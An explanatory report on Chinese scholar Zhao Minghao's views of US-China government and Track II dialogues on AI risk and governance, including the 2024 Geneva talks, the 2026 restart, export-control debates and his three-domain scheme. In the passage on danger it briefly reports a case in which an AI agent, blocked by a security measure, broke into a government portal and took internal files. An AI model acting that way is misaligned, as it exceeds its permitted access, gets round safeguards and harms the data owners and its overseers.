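# Zhao Minghao on US–China talks about AI risk and governance

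## Who Zhao Minghao is and how the official AI talks began

Zhao Minghao is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, deputy director of its Center for American Studies and a specialist in US–China relations. Since 2024, he has occasionally commented on the two governments' talks about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and how to govern it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold these talks in November 2023. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and had not met again when Donald Trump and Xi agreed two years later to restart the talks. A few weeks before that agreement, at a conference in Shanghai, Zhao urged both countries to consider resuming the talks and to build them up gradually.

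Zhao's statements on the subject are few and short, and some are signed articles. The Shanghai remarks give the most detail on how the talks might work, but only the host university's summaries of them are public.

### Zhao's career

Zhao earned a doctorate in international relations at Peking University and moved to Fudan University in 2019 from the China Center for Contemporary World Studies, the think tank of the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Most of Zhao's research deals with American strategy towards China. *ZHAO Minghao* (2014), a biography that Fudan's Institute of International Studies has since extended, lists publications including a 2016 book on whether a "new type" of Sino-US relationship is possible, several studies of Washington's response to the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad), and a 2021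 article on US technology competition with China titled "integrated suppression". It lists nothing on the technical side of AI safety. Zhao came to AI through work on great-power rivalry, and the newer biography at Tsinghua University's CISS adds "the technology–security nexus" to the research interests.

Zhao is a non-resident fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. He also belongs to the Chinese committee of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a body for unofficial talks on regional security.

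The extent of Zhao's influence inside the Chinese government is hard to establish. Zhao's own biography at Fudan says that the policy reports "have informed Chinese high-ranking leaders", including members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. The CISS biography makes the same claim more briefly. Neither gives the title, date or subject of any report. Both name official bodies that have paid for Zhao's research, including the Foreign Ministry and the Academy of Military Sciences, so some access to officials is plausible, but this does not show that anyone in government acted on Zhao's advice about AI.

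Zhao has also taken part in unofficial talks. His biography at Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, *ZHAO Minghao*, says he joined a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" as a member of delegations organised by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) and other institutions. The biography gives no date for the dialogue, and the otherwise similar text at CISS has "China-U.S. Strategic Dialogue" in the same place. In May 2025 Zhao travelled to the United States for several meetings of scholars, including a US–China dialogue of the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, according to *Prof. Zhao Minghao Visits the U.S. for Academic Exchange* (2025) from Fudan University's Institute of International Studies.

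### Official and unofficial talks

In diplomacy, Track I talks are between representatives of two governments. Track II talks are between scholars, former officials and industry experts, none of whom can bind a government.

Only Track I talks, which are between official delegations, can commit a state to something. A delegation can also include the agencies that would have to carry out the commitment. But its members have positions to defend, and they meet only when both leaderships want them to.

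Track II participants have more freedom. In *From Geneva*, a podcast of the Brookings Institution in Washington, the former US officials Hass and Edelman (2026) discuss what they have learned from seven years of such talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security. Edelman says that participants explore ideas for overlapping policies, while the governments keep "total deniability" and may take up some of the results or none. Serving officials, Edelman adds, seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of a single point. Hass and Edelman have an interest in promoting Track II because they practise it, but they make only a modest claim for it. They say it can never have more access than Track I and can at most contribute better ideas.

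Such talks sometimes end in a document. In October 2025, former officials and experts from both countries met off the record in Beijing for the eighth round of a series on the digital economy. Semiconductors were among the subjects, and the hosts published the result as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The agreement records what the participants could accept and does not bind either government.

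*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) predicted that the most productive work on AI and military security would take place in unofficial (Track II) talks, where experts had already clarified terms, gone through cases and simulated conflicts involving AI. It considered a formal treaty unlikely. Unofficial talks can therefore help prepare for an official commitment on AI, but government officials still have to make it.

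### The agreement of November 2023

The official channel began at a summit on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate south of San Francisco, where Biden and Xi agreed to set up government talks on AI. Xinhua reported the agreement in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

From the first day the two governments described the purpose differently. The summary that the White House issued presented the talks as a way to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and to "improve AI safety". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), put the talks in a list of areas for "dialogue and cooperation", beside a working group on narcotics, and did not mention risk in connection with them. Elsewhere in the same statement Xi objected to American export controls, investment screening and sanctions, on the ground that they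 damage China's legitimate interests. (Export controls here are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology to China.)

The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement a "modest deliverable". It noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear and that the Chinese wording was vaguer than the American. The vagueness was useful to Beijing because chips could be raised under an agenda headed "cooperation", but not obviously under one headed "safety".

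### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Six months later the officials met. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, which gives the fullest list of participants. Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side. China also sent people from its science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the party's foreign affairs office. The US Department of Commerce, which administers the chip controls, also took part. The list includes nobody from either country's defence ministry.

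Afterwards, each government gave its own account of what it had raised. A spokesperson for the National Security Council told the Associated Press that the Americans had expressed concern over "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and called the exchange on safety and risk management "candid and constructive" (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). The Chinese delegation called for the United Nations to be the main channel of AI governance and protested against US "restrictions and repression" in the field, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The two sides agreed on little more than that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and that they would keep carrying out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

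The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out in its commentary *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that the delegates were mid-level officials and that neither government had aimed at a substantive outcome, but that the meeting still set a precedent. Looking back in 2026, Hass was much harsher. He called the Biden-era attempt "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, and said the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve.

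China-US Focus, however, wrote of months of preparation. Both accounts can be true, because officials can prepare for months and still not settle what a meeting is for. The public statements support Hass at least on the lack of a settled purpose. The Americans came to discuss dangerous uses of AI, including Chinese ones. The Chinese delegation wanted relief from the technology restrictions and, as China-US Focus reported, proposed joint research projects. Neither side had an obvious reason to give way on the other's main subject.

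### The lapse and the agreement of May 2026

In late August 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent two days in talks with Wang Yi, China's senior foreign policy official. According to the Chinese press release, which Geopolitechs translated in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), the two sides agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks. That round did not take place, but Biden and Xi affirmed in November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

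The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan, Zhao's own university, writes in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that after Trump returned to office in January 2025, the second round never reached the agenda and the mechanism was "effectively at a standstill". This dating emphasizes the change of president, which explains why the gap lasted but explains less well why it opened, since the Biden administration had almost five months after the August agreement to hold the meeting.

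The unofficial talks continued meanwhile. On 28 February 2025 a China–US AI Track Two Dialogue met for the third time, by video link. Wang Chao, president of CPIFA, chaired the Chinese delegation. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, chaired the American one. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) names eight Chinese participants, and Zhao is not among them. The two sides discussed the risks of AI and possible recommendations, and said they were willing to keep talking.

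By early 2026, Chinese scholars were publicly calling for the official channel to reopen. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used the World Economic Forum in Davos in January to call for reviving the Track I dialogue, as the newsletter AI Safety in China notes in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Zhao Minghao made his call at the Shanghai Forum on 25 April.

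Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Zhao Minghao was probably recommending something that was already on its way, so his remarks should not be credited with the agreement. He made them less than three weeks before the summit, and according to the Fudan centre, trade and economic officials from both countries had already been working on AI questions.

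The two governments again used different terms to describe their new agreement. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from "non-state actors". Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the common good of the international community. Bessent at first expected talks within four to eight weeks. In July, however, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the governments were planning them for September, with Bessent leading the American delegation. On 3 September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, still dated the last official dialogue to May 2024. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Zhao is a fellow.

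### Zhao's texts, 2023 to 2026

- 10 November 2023, signed article. Days before the Biden–Xi summit, Zhao wrote about getting relations back on course. The summary on China-US Focus' author page *Zhao Minghao* does not mention AI.
- 29 February 2024, signed article. Also for China-US Focus, on American efforts to widen the technology gap with China.
- April 2024, reported remark. Fudan University's Center for American Studies carries a news report in which Zhao comments on US–China diplomacy in general, including the view that the two countries should not hold a dialogue merely for its own sake.
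- 23 May 2024, signed article. Zhao (2024), in *Blinken’s Diplomatic Tightrope*, names AI once, in a list of areas for cooperation, and passes over the Geneva talks of nine days earlier.
- 17 June 2024, signed article in Chinese. Zhao (2024), in *美国对华地缘技术施压有增无减* (roughly, "US geotechnological pressure on China keeps growing"), discusses the Geneva talks directly. It appeared in *Global Times*, and it is the main signed source for Zhao's view of them.
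- 13 September 2024, signed article. Zhao (2024), in *Can China-U.S. Relations Move Forward?*, counts the intergovernmental AI dialogue among the things that Sullivan and Wang had agreed to continue.
- 25 April 2026, reported remarks at the Shanghai Forum. Fudan's AI governance centre published two English summaries. The first is a paragraph in Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Shanghai Forum 2026 Sub-Forum on “Global AI Governance* (2026), dated 28 April. The second, Zhao (2026), in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, followed on 6 May under Zhao's name, and only there does the proposal to resume official talks appear. The two differ in wording and in the risks they mention. The later one also refers to a "potential" second Trump administration, more than a year after Trump had taken office, so its phrasing may owe something to an editor or translator.

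## Why Zhao wants talks and doubts that they are enough

Zhao's fullest comment on the Geneva talks comes at the start of an article he wrote for the Chinese edition of *Global Times* in June 2024, almost five weeks after the meeting. He wrote that the two governments had opened a new channel on their leaders' initiative, and he called the meeting an important effort to find a healthy way of dealing with each other over emerging technologies. Most of the article is about American pressure on Chinese technology, which he argues had not eased at all. He grants that the talks had made progress, but he does not think they had changed what Washington was doing.

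Zhao does not seem to have commented on Biden and Xi's commitment to hold AI talks when they made it. In early January 2024 he wrote about US–China relations in general, and China-US Focus' author page summarises the piece as describing a thaw on a weak foundation, with no change in Washington's policy of competition. The summary does not mention AI. Zhao's view of the commitment therefore has to come from the June article, which he wrote after the first meeting.

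### The argument of June 2024

Zhao begins by calling AI a double-edged sword and citing two Americans on its risks. Elon Musk expected new models to surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025 and warned of "profound risks". Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, worries that people will find it hard to see an AI disaster coming.

Zhao also writes that competition between the great powers is growing more complex and intense while AI advances quickly, and that Washington counts AI among the fields it must win. He does not explain in detail how this rivalry makes the risks harder to manage. He ends by warning of a "lose-lose" trap in which a new technology gets out of control.

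Zhao spends most of the article on who drives the rivalry and blames American institutions. He writes that national security agencies now lead the technology competition with China, so Washington treats more and more questions as matters of security, and that companies work closely with these agencies. His main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies machine learning and computer vision to warfare. According to Zhao, Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft and Maxar did most of the development, and US forces have used Maven to identify targets in Yemen, Iraq and Syria. He adds that the Pentagon hopes to have more than 1,000 AI-piloted combat drones by 2028, each for a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35 fighter.

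Zhao also argues that Washington has given technological tasks to the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and to AUKUS, its security pact with Britain and Australia. Members of Congress were promoting the ENFORCE Act, which he describes as a bill on AI competition, and the Biden administration was considering export controls on large AI models as well as on chips.

Zhao concludes that the great powers need to set "boundaries and rules" for their technological competition, but he does not say what these would be or who would enforce them. He also does not say that talks should wait until the pressure eases, though a reader could easily conclude this from his premises.

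The premise about danger does not depend on Musk's timetable, and better evidence for it has appeared since. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) (roughly, "A US–China AI 'turning point'?"), a CCTV News report from October 2026, described two cases. In the first, an OpenAI agent met a security block while collecting Australian health data, then broke into a government portal and took internal files. OpenAI apologised. In the second, which CNN had reported, American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer looked into the report just before they acted. Chinese state television has an interest in publicising American failures, but here it was repeating OpenAI's apology and CNN's reporting. The ship case better illustrates Zhao's point about rivalry, because an ordinary software error could have caused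 a confrontation at sea.

American officials now accept part of this reasoning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides disagree much more about who is responsible for the rivalry.

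### Geotechnology and the expectation of lasting pressure

Before the Geneva meeting, Zhao had already worked out why he expected continued pressure. He calls his approach geotechnology, the study of how technology interacts with geopolitics and great-power competition. In his February essay for China-US Focus, *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens*, Zhao (2024) places it alongside two older approaches, geopolitics and geoeconomics, and gives it three dimensions.

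One dimension is national power. A country's technological level affects its economic and military strength and the appeal of its model of development, so governments build technology into their security strategies and try to depend less on rivals. Another dimension is the influence of companies. Zhao borrows the word "technopolar" from Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, to describe a world in which technology firms are major players in their own right, and he cites the role of SpaceX's Starlink service and Planet Labs' satellite images in the war in Ukraine. The third dimension is alliances. Governments coordinate export controls, investment screening and technical standards with their partners, which ties technology to supply chains, military security and ideology.

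If Zhao is right about this, an official dialogue on AI can affect only a small part of the rivalry. Two delegations may agree on how to report an accident, but that would not change defence contracts or allied export rules. Several passages in the June article, including those on Bremmer and Starlink, repeat the February essay almost word for word. Zhao was interpreting the Geneva meeting through a view he already held, and nothing he reports about the meeting tests that view. In principle the three dimensions apply to any great power, but nearly all his examples are American.

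His paper on chips, *US Chip Containment against China from a Geo-Technological Perspective*, shows more precisely why he expects the pressure to last. Zhao cites figures for 2020 that give American firms 47 per cent of the world chip market and firms in mainland China 5 per cent. Washington tightened its restrictions despite this advantage. Zhao dates the change to September 2022, when Jake Sullivan said that staying ahead was not enough and that the United States should widen the gap as far as it could. Unlike a fixed lead of, say, two generations of chips, that goal gives Washington no point at which it can stop adding restrictions. The export rules of October 2022 followed a month later. They covered chips and chipmaking equipment and, in Zhao's account, also barred American citizens and green-card holders from supporting China's chip industry.

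In a later paper, *Technology Hawks, National Security and the U.S. Strategic Competition against China*, Zhao (2025) describes a group of business, political and academic figures behind the policy who want faster decoupling and limits on China's technological development. He argues that venture capital firms and technology companies work with the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA, and that both major US parties support the competition. Because many in the technology elite backed Trump, Zhao expected the hawks to gain influence and pressure on China to increase. By April 2026, he thought American AI policy had moved from governing risk to accelerating innovation, according to the organisers' summary of his Shanghai remarks.

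Cai Cuihong, Zhao's colleague at Fudan's Center for American Studies, also sees continuity. In an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha, *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026) ("What difficulties does China face in AI competition with the US?"), Cai says the last three US administrations all regarded China as the most important strategic competitor in AI. Their methods grew broader. Trump's first administration acted against particular firms and deals, Biden's acted against every stage of building advanced AI, and Trump's second has made AI part of its technology diplomacy worldwide.

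Events since 2025 fit Zhao's forecast only in part. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Reuters reported that the US Department of Commerce had allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Research assistants at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, who recount the report, do not see the approval as a general softening. The US government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and Nvidia had not yet delivered any when they wrote. Still, the approval would be unexpected if pressure were simply rising.

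Zhao has continued to stress US pressure on China. In a newspaper column of 2 December 2026, he examined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that brings allies together on critical minerals, chips, data centres and other parts of the AI supply chain. Zhao considers its main promoter, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, a typical technology hawk. Zhao argues that Washington is moving from defence to attack, because it now wants to keep American technology from China and also to make other countries depend on it. He advises Beijing to respond through bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization and by narrowing the digital divide. The column does not mention the official US–China dialogue on AI, which had restarted by then.

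AI is also absent from two articles that Zhao wrote for *China Daily* on meetings between Trump and Xi. Zhao (2025), *Xi-Trump meeting vital for steering Sino-US ties*, discusses tariffs, trade and investment. Zhao (2026), *New vision for stable, constructive ties*, mentions technology once, in a list of areas with "deep-seated differences". The second article appeared on the last day of the Beijing summit, before the Chinese Foreign Ministry had confirmed the agreement on AI talks. Timing may therefore explain that omission, but it explains less well why the December column leaves out the talks. The AI dialogue is probably a minor part of Zhao's thinking about the relationship, and it would be wrong to describe him as a campaigner on the subject.

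### What Zhao leaves out about China

In the June article, Zhao says the United States is at the forefront of weaponizing AI and calls the Pentagon a driver of an AI arms race. He does not mention Chinese military AI, although an arms race has at least two sides. He knows the technology has military value for China, since the conclusion of his chip paper recommends that China build up its own chip industry partly to support its military security, much the same reason American officials give for restricting chips.

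Zhao has not answered this objection in the texts discussed here. A defender could say that he studies the United States and was writing about American policy, and that rules for the competition would bind both countries whoever started it. If China is developing similar weapons, rules are needed even more. This supports Zhao's conclusion well but weakens his account of the cause. American restraint would be the obvious remedy if the United States alone were driving the race, but if both countries are driving it, China would have to put its own military programmes on the agenda, which Zhao does not suggest in the article.

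His account of Geneva similarly omits the American complaint about Chinese misuse of AI. He writes only that the two sides exchanged views on technological risks, global governance and other issues, and then lists American actions at length. The best reply, which again is not his, is that an accusation gives both governments a reason to keep talking, since one can present its evidence and the other can respond. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* that both sides called the meeting "constructive", so the complaint evidently did not ruin it. But rules that dealt only with export controls and Pentagon programmes would not address the concern the Americans brought to Geneva.

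### Whether export controls help or hurt the talks

Zhao thinks talks are not enough because of American pressure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks more pressure is the way to make the talks serious. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit, he argues that the Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He puts the gap between the two countries at eight months. He expects Beijing to use talks to seek technology, and to refuse any real limit on its own development, as long as it believes it can close that gap.

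He proposes closing the loopholes through which Chinese firms still buy, rent or smuggle American computing power. He estimates that this could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that a China that far behind would welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would keep its side of a bargain for fear that the United States would detect cheating and retaliate. Until then, he wants the dialogue limited to safety, with export controls off the agenda.

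McGuire's main evidence is the Geneva talks, where he says the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Chinese did complain about the controls, but his description of their delegation leaves out the officials from China's science and industry ministries.

Zhao has not replied to McGuire, but two of his texts contain part of an answer. McGuire's plan fails if the American lead cannot grow much, and in the chip paper Zhao reports the view that American restrictions can slow China without stopping it, and may backfire. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had moved from 14-nanometre to 7-nanometre production, and Chinese firms were looking for ways to train advanced models with fewer or weaker chips. Controls also cost the United States and its allies money. Zhao cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American chip firms would lose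 18 per cent of the global market and 37 per cent of their revenue if all sales to Chinese customers were banned.

This evidence dates from 2023, and McGuire has a strong reply to it. He expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and he blames the remaining leaks on loopholes that Washington could close. But the Fudan centre cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena benchmark was only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. China is clearly short of computing power, but this has not so far produced an equally large gap between the models.

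Zhao's other answer concerns political will. In his May 2026 *China Daily* article, he writes that American policymakers learned from the tariff war that even extreme pressure would not make Beijing yield. He also credits China's own tactic of "fighting for talks" with bringing stability. So Zhao and McGuire each believe that only their own country's pressure improves negotiations. The tariff war is a poor guide to AI in any case, because China could use its control of rare earths to threaten American industry, but by Zhao's own account it is the dependent side in advanced chips.

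Other Chinese scholars link the controls to the talks more directly. The Fudan research assistants call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both countries' sincerity in the AI dialogue, and they cite a Brookings report saying that controls could speed up the growth of an independent Chinese supply chain. Cai warns that further pressure on Chinese models would lead China to compete through open-source models instead of chasing closed American ones. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so this shift would make it harder to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, the purpose Bessent gave for the talks in May.

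McGuire's own account raises two further difficulties. He notes that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. If the United States greatly extended its lead and then offered to negotiate, they would take this as confirmation of that view. The bargain also requires the United States to accept limits when it is furthest ahead. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so it is hard to imagine him making such a concession.

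The official talks so far do not settle the dispute. China agreed to them in 2023 and attended in 2024 while the October 2022 controls were in force, so controls do not by themselves keep Beijing away. In September 2026 Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and he kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel and planned another round of dialogue for November. The narrow agenda that McGuire recommends had produced a result, but without the maximum pressure he also wants, since Washington had approved the H200 sales only months before.

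Chips also remain close to the agenda. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson placed the September exchange within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, where Beijing can easily raise export controls. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, had argued that month that dialogue could not end strategic rivalry but could help manage shared risks and keep competition from leading to a crisis. An incident channel fits that modest aim and does not require either country to slow its development of AI. McGuire's prediction is about agreements that would require a slowdown, and the two governments have not announced one.

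## How Zhao would organise the dialogue

In his Shanghai Forum remarks, of which Fudan published a short English summary on 6 May 2026, Zhao suggests dividing "technological activities" into three domains: foundational research, commercial applications and sensitive military uses. He wants dialogue to advance in a "gradual, pragmatic, and modular manner", and he asks both countries to consider resuming intergovernmental consultations on AI.

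The wording may be an editor's, since on the same day Fudan's AI governance centre published similar English summaries of other speakers' remarks, including Lu (2026), *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, and Feng (2026), *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration*. The summary of Zhao's talk contains no definitions and leaves open whether each domain would have its own talks and which officials would attend, so any account of how the scheme would work in practice is an interpretation.

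### What the three adjectives could mean

"Gradual" most naturally means that officials start with small steps and move to harder ones once those work. They might exchange the names of people to call after an AI accident, then agree on what counts as an accident, and only later discuss rules for military systems. Sun Chenghao of CISS recommends much the same order in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the centre's AI team. On military questions, he would have the two governments build on principles they already share before they try substantive talks, and he sees more room for cooperation elsewhere. Zhao's summary fits this reading imperfectly, because the few topics it names include nuclear command and control, which is not a small first step.

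"Pragmatic" suggests choosing subjects on which both countries gain, whatever each thinks of the other's motives. Edelman similarly describes the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua as based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. But American and Chinese officials could still disagree about whether it is pragmatic to bring chips into the talks, with the Americans wanting to keep them out and the Chinese wanting to include them.

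"Modular" probably means separate talks on separate subjects, so that one can advance while another is stuck. Zhao had used the Chinese word for "modular" in his June 2024 article to describe the technology alliances that the United States and its partners were building. If the English summary translates the same word, he may be recommending that the United States and China organise their talks in the way he had seen those alliances organised.

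Dividing the dialogue into separate talks protects each one only if both governments keep disputes elsewhere from interrupting it. In August 2022, Beijing suspended its climate talks with Washington in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the 2024 AI talks somewhat like those earlier climate dialogues, as a "cooperation pillar" of the wider relationship. The Americans saw the AI talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. A government that values talks partly as a sign of good relations has a reason to break them off when relations are bad, even if officials have divided the agenda into separate talks.

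The division would also affect who attends. The Chinese list of participants in Geneva included neither country's defence ministry, so talks on sensitive military uses would need different delegations.

### One model in three domains

The three domains are easiest to test on a single case. Suppose a company publishes research on a new training method, then releases a general model built with that method for anyone to download. Factories use the model to plan maintenance. A military staff adapts a copy to compare supply routes and propose courses of action to a commander.

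All of this is plausible. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) count more than 10,000 derivatives of Alibaba's open Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Feng, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, said at the Shanghai Forum that large language models were already part of operational command systems.

If governments sorted technologies, they would have to put this model into one category. Calling it military would bring the researchers and factories into the most secretive part of the relationship, while calling it commercial would leave out the military staff. If governments sorted activities instead, officials could discuss how researchers test the model in one set of talks, how companies report its failures in another, and how much a commander may rely on it in a third. The summary's phrase "technological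 activities" suggests this approach, but the summary doesn't explain the phrase.

People already draw such lines in practice. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026) describes a dispute between the US government and the American company Anthropic over its model Claude. The company insisted on keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government then told the agencies concerned to phase out its products. Zhao's scheme can accommodate this dispute because it was about what people may do with one model. But a company drew the line, and companies do not normally take part in intergovernmental consultations.

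Zhao's scheme conflicts with his own analysis. He has argued that commercial firms did most of the work on Project Maven, and in the same article he counts universities, research institutes and technology companies among the forces indispensable to American foreign and security policy. If he is right, the same organisations work in all three domains, and officials in either capital will suspect that a concession on research or trade will help the other side's armed forces. Lu and Cai write more generally that AI's dual use blurs the boundaries between war and peace, civilian and military, and development and application.

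Three problems remain even if both governments accept the sorting. First, nobody outside the military staff can see what the military does with its copy of the model. Officials would know where to discuss a military use, but the category would not help them find out that it exists. Second, the decision to release the model belongs to no single domain. The release is both a scientific publication and a business strategy, and it makes the model available to every army with enough computers. The company also decides before any of the later uses exist. Third, the three domains have no obvious place for criminal misuse, although Zhao wants the two governments to discuss biosecurity. A terrorist who uses the model to help make a pathogen is not doing foundational research, running a business or acting as a military.

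### Two other Chinese classifications

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue, a doctoral student there, published a four-part framework about six months before Zhao's remarks. They would manage competition in basic research, collaborate on research into risks, look for complementary strengths in civilian uses, and concentrate on crisis management in security. Three of these fields closely match Zhao's domains. The resemblance only weakly supports Zhao's scheme, because the scholars know each other's work. Lu and Cai cite Zhao's chip paper, and Lu spoke at the same forum as Zhao.

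Their version is more useful to a negotiator because it assigns a kind of relationship to each field, which Zhao's summary does not, and lists research into risks separately. Chinese and American experts could then compare ways of testing whether the model helps hackers while their companies kept competing over the training method.

Lu and Cai are also realistic about basic research, which looks like the easiest field for cooperation. Citing the US National Science Foundation, they say that almost 40 per cent of American AI research in 2023 involved international collaboration, and they add that the share has since fallen markedly. However, they set out the four-part framework in the article's abstract and do not develop it in the body. There they recommend joint research on generative AI and brain-inspired computing as an "academic bridge", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that basic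 research is mainly a field of competition.

Qi Haotian of Peking University sorts by risk instead of by field. In *超越二元论* (roughly, "Beyond dualism"), Qi (2025) combines the level of risk, meaning how much harm an application could do, with how readily people can recognise the risk in advance. Tests and audits often reveal coding errors or data leaks early, but they are much less likely to reveal dangers that arise when several systems interact or when a system meets conditions its designers did not foresee.

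The combinations give four kinds of relationship. When a risk is serious and easy to recognise, even rivals who distrust each other tend to cooperate to contain it. When it is serious but hard to recognise, each side fears the other's advantage, so they race. Minor risks that are easy to recognise leave room for joint development. Minor risks that are hard to recognise lead countries to keep their distance and develop their own systems.

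Applied to the openly released model, the three schemes give these results:

| Activity | Zhao's domain | Lu and Cai's approach | Qi's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers test whether the model helps hackers | Foundational research | Collaborate on risks | None directly, but testing makes risks easier to recognise |
| A factory plans its maintenance | Commercial applications | Seek complementary strengths | Joint development |
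| A military staff asks for courses of action | Sensitive military uses | Manage crises | Race |
| A state brings the model into nuclear decisions | Sensitive military uses | Manage crises | Containment |

Zhao's domain of sensitive military uses thus combines two activities on which Qi expects governments to behave in opposite ways. Qi's chapter in the CISS collection divides military AI into levels. Competition is most direct at the tactical level, where both countries want faster and more accurate weapons. They also compete at the strategic level, which includes nuclear deterrence, but there each has reason to fear a loss of control. This may explain how Zhao can ask for gradual talks and still put a nuclear topic near the top of the list, since both sides can recognise the danger of a subject even when it is extremely sensitive.

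Qi's theory also suggests that progress can come gradually, as better testing makes a danger easier to recognise and two countries that were racing begin to contain it together. This is a good argument for starting with research into risks, as Lu and Cai would.

The theory has weaknesses as a guide to negotiation. Qi chose cases because they were typical of each type, so they illustrate the theory but do not test it. The level of risk also depends partly on perception, as Qi acknowledges. If one government thinks an application is dangerous and the other does not, the first will take precautions while the second looks for cooperation. Officials would therefore have to agree on the risks before they could use Qi's categories to plan talks, but reaching that agreement is one purpose of the talks. Zhao's domains are cruder, but they correspond roughly to the ministries that would have to send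 people.

### Unofficial talks

Zhao does not appear to have published any proposal for Track II talks on AI. The Shanghai summary mentions only intergovernmental consultations. His closest remark comes from a November 2025 speech in Hong Kong, where he recommended "engaging experts, policymakers, and civil society" on the growing entanglement of technology and national security, according to his own department's report, *Prof. Zhao Minghao Participates in the Sixth Hong Kong–U.S. Forum* (2025). The remark concerns technology in general and does not describe a separate unofficial channel. Zhao has, however, attended unofficial meetings, including a scholars' conference in Beijing in July 2023; *Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy, 2024) lists the participants.

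His analysis nevertheless gives a reason to want unofficial talks. If companies build much of the technology, they need to be part of the discussion. Edelman points out that no state has a monopoly on AI, and that "intergovernmental" generally means companies and civil society are not invited. Unofficial talks can include both. Tsinghua CISS's May 2026 podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* had a guest from Alibaba's research institute and a segment on what industry can contribute to Track II.

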